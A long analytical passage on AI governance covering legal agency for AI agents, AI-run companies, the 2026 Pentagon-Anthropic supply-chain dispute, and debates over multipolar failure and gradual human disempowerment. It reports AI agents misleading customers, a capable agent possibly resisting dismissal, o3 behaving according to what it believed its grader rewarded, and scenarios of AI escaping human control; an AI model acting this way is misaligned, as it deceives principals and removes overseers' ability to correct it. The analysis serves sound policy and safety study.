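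A company's explanation of its own conduct is imperfect evidence, particularly when it also favours the company's commercial interests. Every leading developer could give the same reason and cite the others. The reason could still be true, since each firm in the game is responding to the other. But Anthropic is one of the strongest developers, so its choices also put pressure on its rivals.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety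 researchers, and people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The critics and the company agree that there is a race but disagree about whether it excuses taking part. The game can't settle this, because it assumes that firms care only about profit, and a company that presents itself as unusually responsible has invited people to expect more. The statement may also change the incentives its signatories object to, because it came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for recklessness could be expensive. In the game's terms, the signatories were trying to impose a charge, but nobody yet knows whether it is large enough to matter.

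### When caution pays

Competition doesn't always reward the least careful firm. Carlsmith notes that pharmaceutical companies do not generally race to abandon safety, even though being first to market is very valuable. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised the minimum standard. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A cleaning robot that sometimes killed the customer's cat would also be unprofitable. Some deployers of AI agents already show restraint. ExxonMobil, for example, gave a data engineering agent less autonomy than it could have handled.

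Insurance could turn such risks into a regular cost. Suppose that automating gives a firm a 1% chance each year of an accident costing 150, in the units of the game. An insurer charging the expected loss would set an annual premium of 1.5, enough to make supervision the better choice. The premium would count against automation in the firm's accounts even if the firm doubted the danger.

But the premium covers only losses that come back to the firm. If two thirds of the damage fell on strangers who could not trace it or sue, the insurer would charge 0.5, and both firms would automate. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters bear little of the harm they cause. He adds that each deployment may increase the overall danger only slightly, even if many together lead to disaster.

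This caution also depends on someone noticing the fault. A developer will usually catch an obvious fault in testing, and customers will reject an agent that fails openly in its first week. But they have no reason to reject one that behaves well in every test and misbehaves only in rare circumstances that nobody has tried. Carlsmith worries most about such systems because the better they perform in testing, the harder it is for a firm with competitors not to use them.

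## How contracts and ownership authorise AI to act

Competition may give a firm a reason to let an agent spend its money, but a hotel holds a room for the agent only because a firm with a card account has promised to pay. Suppose the expense firm lets its agent book travel as well as file claims. The model could already fill in a booking form. Connecting the company card makes the firm responsible for paying for the agent's bookings, but doesn't make the model any more capable.

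Whenever an AI agent buys, signs or pays, it uses a power that belongs to somebody else. American common law doesn't count the software as an agent. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of that law, which limits the role to people, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe duties. If an AI agent books a hotel room and the bill goes unpaid, the hotel cannot sue the software, so courts need a rule for deciding who counts as having made the booking.

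### Whom an automated contract binds

The usual rule binds whoever uses the software. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two programs form a contract even if no person looks at the terms. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislatures that also covers AI. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because no person reviewed what the system did. The parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, here the firm rather than the model's developer.

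The firm is generally responsible even for actions by the agent that it did not expect. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. Suppose the agent books 80 hotel rooms instead of 8. If the hotel knows the firm has 12 employees, it should suspect a mistake and probably could not enforce the booking. If the firm has 5,000 employees, the hotel has no reason to ask, and the firm has to pay. This exception may apply less often as agents become familiar, because a firm that knows agents make such errors could reasonably have expected one.

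In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge matters when programs make a contract. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they were void because of a mistake. Since the programs knew nothing in the legal sense, the majority asked what the selling program's programmer had known or believed when writing it. The majority found no knowledge of a mistake and upheld the contracts. That test suits a program with fixed rules but would be much harder to apply to a language model, whose developer never considered the transaction and whose user may have typed only a sentence.

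### Hidden information, discretion and loyalty

A firm that has to honour whatever its agent signs needs a way to keep the agent working towards the firm's goals. Economists have studied this as the principal-agent problem, and lawyers have developed duties for human agents to address it. Kolt applies both approaches to an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

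Before a general-purpose AI agent starts running a shop, the user can't easily tell whether it is able to. Afterwards, the user can count the money but may not find out that the agent misled customers to earn it. The law requires a human agent to disclose facts that the principal would want to know. Applying this duty to an AI agent would require determining what the agent knows, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

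The user has also left the agent much discretion, because the instruction doesn't specify what to sell, to whom, or how to advertise it. A human agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask. Kolt quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, who observed that an agent is permitted to use a power for fewer purposes than the power makes possible. Access tokens don't separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it is able to do. The expense agent's token let it split the hotel bill, although an employee with the same access would have had no authority to falsify the firm's accounts.

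Loyalty is a problem even if an AI agent has no interests of its own. A human agent may not take secret profits from the principal's business, help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But the companies that build them have commercial interests. An AI travel agent might favour hotels that pay its developer, or the developer might train new models on the traveller's data, and the traveller might never learn of the conflict.

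These problems increase when one AI agent creates others. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to consent, or in an emergency when the two cannot communicate. Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the original principal, who may know far less than that agent about what is happening.

### Why pay, monitoring and punishment work poorly

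Employers manage these problems partly by combining occasional checks with penalties. Suppose an employee can gain $50 by padding a claim, and the firm audits one claim in 20. Any penalty above $1,000 makes padding a loss on average, because a twentieth of the penalty exceeds the $50 gain. Losing a job costs most people far more than that, so the firm can leave 95% of claims unchecked. If the penalty means nothing to an AI agent, the same audits catch 5% of its false claims and don't deter the rest.

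Kolt argues that employers' usual ways of controlling workers are all less effective on AI agents. Commissions and profit shares work because people want money, and an AI agent doesn't want money unless somebody builds it to. An agent built that way could have a conflict of interest with its principal, because it would have its own funds to protect. Bonuses also won't prevent the many failures that come from incompetence. Fines, prison and disgrace have no obvious deterrent effect on software. Dismissal remains possible, but it may be expensive if the business depends on the agent, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist.

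Kolt adds that AI agents are hard for people to monitor because they act quickly and are supposed to outperform the people supervising them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults.

The argument is strongest against punishing the AI itself. It is weaker against incentives in general, since the late snapshots of OpenAI's o3 behaved very differently depending on what they believed their grader rewarded. But developers give out those rewards during training, so a deployer that buys the finished model lacks a tool that employers normally have. This supports the model-centred view. Monitoring is in one respect easier than with people, because a harness can record every action an agent takes, which few employees would tolerate. The firm's difficulty is finding time to read the record.

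Dismissal is also easier than Kolt's examples suggest. The expense firm can revoke its agent's token in a second, without notice or severance pay. But this does not deter the next agent, which may well run on the same model.

### A company with no human in charge

In principal-agent theory, an agent acts on behalf of a principal. From 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might allow software to act without one, through a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC can own property, make contracts and sue, and its founders have wide freedom in writing its operating agreement, the contract that governs how it makes decisions.

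In Bayern's procedure, one person founds an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as an AI system decides. The founder transfers the system and some money to the company, then resigns as its only member. This leaves a company with assets and no human owner or manager. The AI still has no legal rights and could not itself serve as a legal agent, but it controls a company that has legal rights and could serve as an agent.

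Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in business law, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would suit criminals and terrorists. A founder could set one up and disappear, leaving the authorities with nobody to imprison. LoPucki doubted that American states would prevent this, because they compete for company registration fees. One permissive state would be enough, since the others generally recognise companies registered there.

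The law may not allow the last step. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can replace. Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* disputes Bayern's account of LLC law, and a judge might well conclude that legislators who wrote rules about members meant companies to have some. There are practical obstacles too. American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it, and whoever hosts the software can switch it off.

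A founder can avoid most of these obstacles by staying on as the sole member and approving everything without reading it. The bank then has a name for its records, and the company satisfies the statute. Victims of any harm also have somebody to pursue, which is an advantage over Bayern's version. But the AI runs the business with as little supervision as before. Requiring every company to have a human member would therefore help with accountability but do little to limit the AI's autonomy.

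### The Pentagon and the "any lawful use" clause

Most customers accept a developer's terms, but the United States Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted different ones. The dispute that followed was over a contract clause, and was partly about whether Claude could ever use lethal force without human approval.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and that in 2025 the department began using versions called Claude Gov. Their usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement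 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all the department's AI services contracts. According to *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the department judged in a strategy document of that date that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

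The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the department did with the model. If the department had breached the policy, Anthropic could have complained, sued or ended the contract. The limit still mattered, because a department that intends to keep its promises will not connect a model to a weapon if its contract forbids it.

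At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

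### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
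| Restrictions the judges stressed | A contract term that Anthropic could not enforce technically | Refusals that Anthropic trained into Claude |
| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and the government abandoned most of this argument. Lin also thought the department had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. A day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were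 "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court decided the second case under the broader law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought the law depended on what it did. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges noted restrictions in Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.

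The different statutes explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Lin found retaliation for criticism. The appeals judges found that the department acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, although they said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions in the other case. The two courts also stressed different parts of the AI system. Anthropic's inability to enforce its contract remotely, which was important in the California case, doesn't rule out refusals by the model itself. One refusal in the California record involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

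The appeals court's reading could apply well beyond this dispute, since developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition argues a law against hostile foreign actors now presumptively covers every government contractor. The argument overstates the immediate effect, because the secretary must still find a significant risk. But a developer that wants to sell to the military now has reason to worry that safety training might count against it.

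The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the administration opposed on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

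### Who should decide

The government's main argument is that democratic authority over the armed forces rests with the president, whom voters choose, and not with Amodei, who was not elected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The appeals court's majority likewise held that the president and the secretary must weigh the risks of using a new technology against those of going without it.

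Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also objects on practical grounds that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they did propose this, a commander would understandably object, because an attack might be over before the company answered.

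Anthropic replied that it was not trying to choose military operations. Amodei told the department that the limits were based on knowledge of how these models behave and fail. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

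The reliability argument depends on technical knowledge that a developer is likely to have, although the department also tests each model and knows more about weapons. The surveillance argument is a political judgement about whether the law is adequate, and Anthropic has no special authority to make that judgement for the country. But the company doesn't need that authority to refuse a sale. Even Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. It is harder to settle whether the department may also penalise a supplier that refuses. Its threat to compel Anthropic's services is difficult to reconcile with a finding that those services are dangerous.

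What a contract allows AI to do also depends on who decides what is lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes the department's own directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023. The department must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. It must also report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These duties keep Congress informed but don't give it a veto. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore lets the department relax an important safeguard by itself. Congress could settle the matter with a statute, which would have more democratic authority than a company's policy or a secretary's memorandum.

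The two sides still describe the disagreement differently. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California ruling records only the two uses Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's refusal also had a limited effect on keeping AI out of these uses. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in that agreement as "safety theater". If the other suppliers' models are good enough, a developer's refusal affects which model the military uses more than how much autonomy the military gives it.

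### What owners and trustees can decide

Developers can make different choices about such contracts partly because different people control each company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that balance, so members of the public cannot sue on these grounds even if the company's AI harms them. Each company therefore has another body meant to protect its mission.

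A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, it ended its cap on investors' profits and issued ordinary shares, of which the Foundation received about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, obtained further conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release. At the time of the restructuring, however, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

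As Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees can influence who runs Anthropic, but they don't approve individual contracts or releases. The design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

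The best-known test of such a structure came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board had clear legal authority to do so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees owned shares in the company, although loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain its decision probably mattered too. The board could not enforce that decision against the people whose work and money the company needed.

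Outside officials had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business, but it dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the two attorneys general. Unlike the board in 2023, the attorneys general did not depend on OpenAI's staff or investors.

The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. The trust did not prevent the company from dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. It says the resulting exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. The refusal shows that a developer can hold to a limit against a powerful customer. It is weaker evidence about the trust, because Amodei and other executives conducted the negotiations in the court record,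 and they might have refused under any ownership.

The refusal also did not ruin the company commercially. On November 19, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised in a stock market listing. Its many new shareholders bought knowing about the dispute, and they may tolerate the two restrictions while the company is growing quickly. A dispute with a customer that Anthropic depended on would be a harder test.

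## Harm produced by firms and markets without a misaligned AI

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, identifiable people made the decision and could have made a different one. Some writers think AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody chooses. Each firm would do much as its owners asked and each AI would do roughly its job, but together they would produce a result that almost everyone opposed. In that case, replacing the worst company would not prevent the catastrophe, and aligning every model might not either.

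### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the best-known story of this kind. In it, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms use it to sell management assistants, which study a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.

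The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Together they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and a new kind of manufacturing in which robots can build almost anything. This group, called the "production web", can eventually run without input from outside companies. One member adapts the assistant to write software, including improvements to the assistant itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

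Customers see only very cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which deprives auditors of the records they rely on. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Lawyers struggle to make a case because American competition policy focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

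### Replacing the participants

Critch retells the story with different participants, and people die out in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks survive by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on spending. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax theirs. A much faster version involves automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency.

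Critch uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if one person gets distracted and has to catch up, or if the leader drops to the back and somebody else picks the route. One can therefore test for such a process by replacing or removing a participant and seeing whether the outcome changes. In the production web scenario, the outcome stays the same because a firm that declines to automate loses business to one that does. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop because it keeps the economy moving towards faster production whenever a participant departs from that path.

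The variants illustrate the idea, but they are not evidence that real markets behave this way, because Critch chose the endings. The test also has a limit, because an outcome can survive the replacement of any single participant and still depend on a disposition that the participants share. Suppose 1,000 firms run the same careless model. Giving one of them a careful model would hardly change the total harm, so the harm would seem not to depend on who takes part. But if the developer retrained the model, all 1,000 firms would change at once and most of the harm might disappear. To rule out a shared disposition, one would have to change every model and find that the harm continued.

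Critch describes the disaster as competitive pressure gradually excluding people from control, but he accepts that one can also say many agents each contributed to it. He compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which can both describe a human body. He wants people to work both on what the agents prefer and on how hard they have to compete.

### Whether the story needs an alignment failure

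The main objection came from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, in the discussion under the post. He argued that a company run by an AI that served its shareholders would automate, trade and invest as fast as any other, but would eventually use the proceeds for the shareholders. If oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure it for them as it had worked to build factories, and it would have warned them long before. An AI that let them suffocate would no longer be serving them, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense. Critch's story seems to include this failure, since he writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that somebody tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the boom.

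One possible reply is that companies that spend money on people lose to companies that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. Suppose investors save 99% of their wealth each period on average, one investor saves only 95%, and all savings double. The average fortune then multiplies by 1.98 each period, and the less thrifty investor's by 1.90. When the average fortune has grown 10,000-fold, the less thrifty investor's has grown about 5,700-fold. That investor's share of the economy has fallen by some 40%, but the investor is far richer than before and can easily afford to stay alive.

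Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can erode it. In his example, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. Then rivals drop such meetings and move faster, so the board tells its AI to do the same. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but they fail to agree to it, and competition law may be an obstacle. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the board cared about and nobody corrected the losses, they would compound, leaving about 37% after 10,000 decisions.

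Christiano did not accept that such an AI was aligned. He saw keeping people content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned", but it is also about whether an AI can serve a board's long-term interests without frequent meetings. If it can, the board loses little by dropping the meetings. If it can't, companies that keep the meetings will lose to companies that drop them, and the pressure Critch describes exists.

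An AI that is perfectly faithful to its principal can also do harm. Suppose 1,000 firms with separate owners can each earn 10 by using a process that causes damage of 20, spread evenly over all the owners. Each firm's owners bear only 0.02 of that 20, so an AI that serves them will use the process. If every firm does so, each firm's owners gain 10 and suffer damage of 20. This is the two-firm game with more players.

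Faithful AI would, however, also tell the owners that they would all gain from a ban. Another participant in the discussion argued that governments could impose one, because their leaders would want to survive and a handful of them accounted for enough of the world economy to force a slowdown. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of some $130 trillion worldwide. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out at 10% or more this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

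Christiano's argument depends on AI that warns people honestly about distant consequences, powerful people who listen, and governments that can act together. Critch's argument requires one of these to fail for long enough that nobody can reverse the damage. Serious harm to large numbers of people plainly doesn't require misaligned AI, since firms run by humans already cause it through pollution. It is much harder to see how everyone, including owners and presidents, could die gradually unless the AI advising them had stopped telling them the truth or they had stopped asking.

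War is the most plausible exception, because it can leave no time to listen. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each promise to annihilate any attacker, and one country's warning system malfunctions and raises a false alarm. The result is the same whether machines retaliate automatically or human officers follow their public instructions. The warning system was faulty, but it had no goal that conflicted with its owners'. Better detectors would make such a war less likely, as would an agreement that removed the threats.

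### Institutions that no longer need people

A company can serve its shareholders faithfully and do nothing for people who own no shares. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve such people partly because of explicit pressures, such as votes and consumer choice, and partly because economies, states and cultures cannot run without people. As AI replaces human work and thought, institutions need people less, which also weakens the explicit pressures somewhat. AI may also pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively than people did.

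Wages connect what businesses make to what people want. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Somebody can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyer has earned some too. If AI did all these jobs, most people would lose their income, and businesses would lose their reason to make what those people wanted. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into other work, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over that work as well.

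States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that neglects its workforce loses revenue, and one that orders its troops to fire on crowds risks their refusal. Governments that rely on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect, while automated police and soldiers would remove the risk of refusal.

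The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but one that destroyed its believers usually disappeared with them. Once AI can create and pass on ideas, those ideas can survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile persona called Sydney, and users posted their conversations with it online. The posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour even in other companies' models.

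These changes might also undermine attempts to correct them. Redistribution would solve the immediate economic problem for people who had lost their wages. But they would then rely on the government for support and have less leverage over it, because it would no longer depend on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might live well but have little say over where most resources go. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to obtain food or land because AI systems could outbid them. The researchers argue that the first could lead to the second and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

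The process could also begin before AI fully replaces people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win business but their work expresses values their human members don't hold, important work will drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or leave some humans in charge. Workers would lose their wages, but human owners of capital would still receive income from it, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned. The owners would have the money to decide what the economy produced and what culture people paid for. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, even with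 alignment solved, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe.

Even under that objection, most people end up badly off. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Davidson agrees that ordinary competition could concentrate power even if nobody set out to seize it. He therefore weakens the claim that all humans would lose control, but accepts much of the claim that institutions can harm most people without a misaligned AI.

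David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, doubts that owners are safe either. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he points out that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. These cases show that ownership doesn't guarantee lasting influence, but they fit relative disempowerment better than absolute, since many aristocrats stayed comfortable and other humans gained the power they lost.

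In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made an objection close to Christiano's. He argued that if people had capable AI aligned with them individually, they could ask how a proposed arrangement would affect their power and reject any that would leave them with none. This wouldn't require much cooperation, because it would be enough that shareholders and politicians selfishly wanted to keep their power. Fabien Roger, another researcher, asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and said the paper's argument lacked a concrete story in which every step was plausible.

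Kulveit replied that organisations, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them. Kulveit's co-author David Krueger argued that a company would fall behind if it spent days consulting people when its rivals' AI could simulate the same meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that leaders could let AI run the organisation and still ask it whether they were about to lose control. That seems right for leaders who want to know. Another commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", arguing that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't make them wiser, and that some people prefer not to hear bad news.

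In the comments on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Duvenaud wrote that he thinks the dispute depends on the factual question of whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Local governments in an arms race might use AI diplomats to negotiate a settlement, or the diplomats might devise cleverer threats. He imagines monkeys who own a valuable forest and have loyal human representatives. The representatives spend their time looking after monkeys, so they earn less than other humans and gradually lose influence. Governments and companies keep taxing the forest land or bidding huge sums for it, until the monkeys have to sell. Paying rent then bankrupts them. Loyal representation fails in this story because it is expensive, but Christiano thought its cost would be tiny.

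Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side, in which companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers preferred flattery, and people might adopt ideologies that justified handing resources to machines. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely on such a scale. He thinks a slow process gives people time to understand and respond to it.

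Slow improvement in AI can still have sudden effects. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, in which the change can be gradual or sudden. In the gradual case, each firm steadily reduces its human share as AI improves. In the sudden case, the economy has already divided into firms with only human workers and firms with only machines. A small improvement in AI can then make the machine firms cheaper and quickly drive the human ones out of business. Employment figures might change little until shortly before this collapse.

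In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues from sociology that scenarios of global decline include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Institutions also differ. The European Union might protect displaced workers better than the United States, and China's government might control deployment more tightly. Resistance and institutional differences make a smooth, uniform global decline unlikely, but they are less reassuring about the final result, since Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so protest is likely to be most effective before AI can replace the protesters.

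The claim that disempowerment would be permanent also needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic means to restore it. Dependence on AI doesn't establish either part. A city, for example, depends on its water company but can still replace the managers. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect human influence to decline, but much weaker reasons to think nobody could ever recover it.

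### Corporations as artificial agents

Kulveit's reply to Greenblatt assumes that an institution can pursue something other than what its members want. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how this can happen. On their account, a group is an agent if it forms its own judgements and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency, and these judgements can differ from those of most members. *From Legal Fiction to Collective Agency* places List and Pettit among the defenders of a robust form of group personhood.

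Suppose the expense firm's three directors agree to remove confirmation prompts only if the AI agent is accurate enough and the law allows it.

| | Accurate enough? | Lawful? | Remove the prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on all three questions, the firm accepts both conditions but rejects what follows from them. They can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and accepting the consequence. The firm then removes the prompts, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Nobody has lied or broken a rule. The decision comes from how the firm combines the directors' opinions, so replacing one director with another who holds the same views changes nothing.

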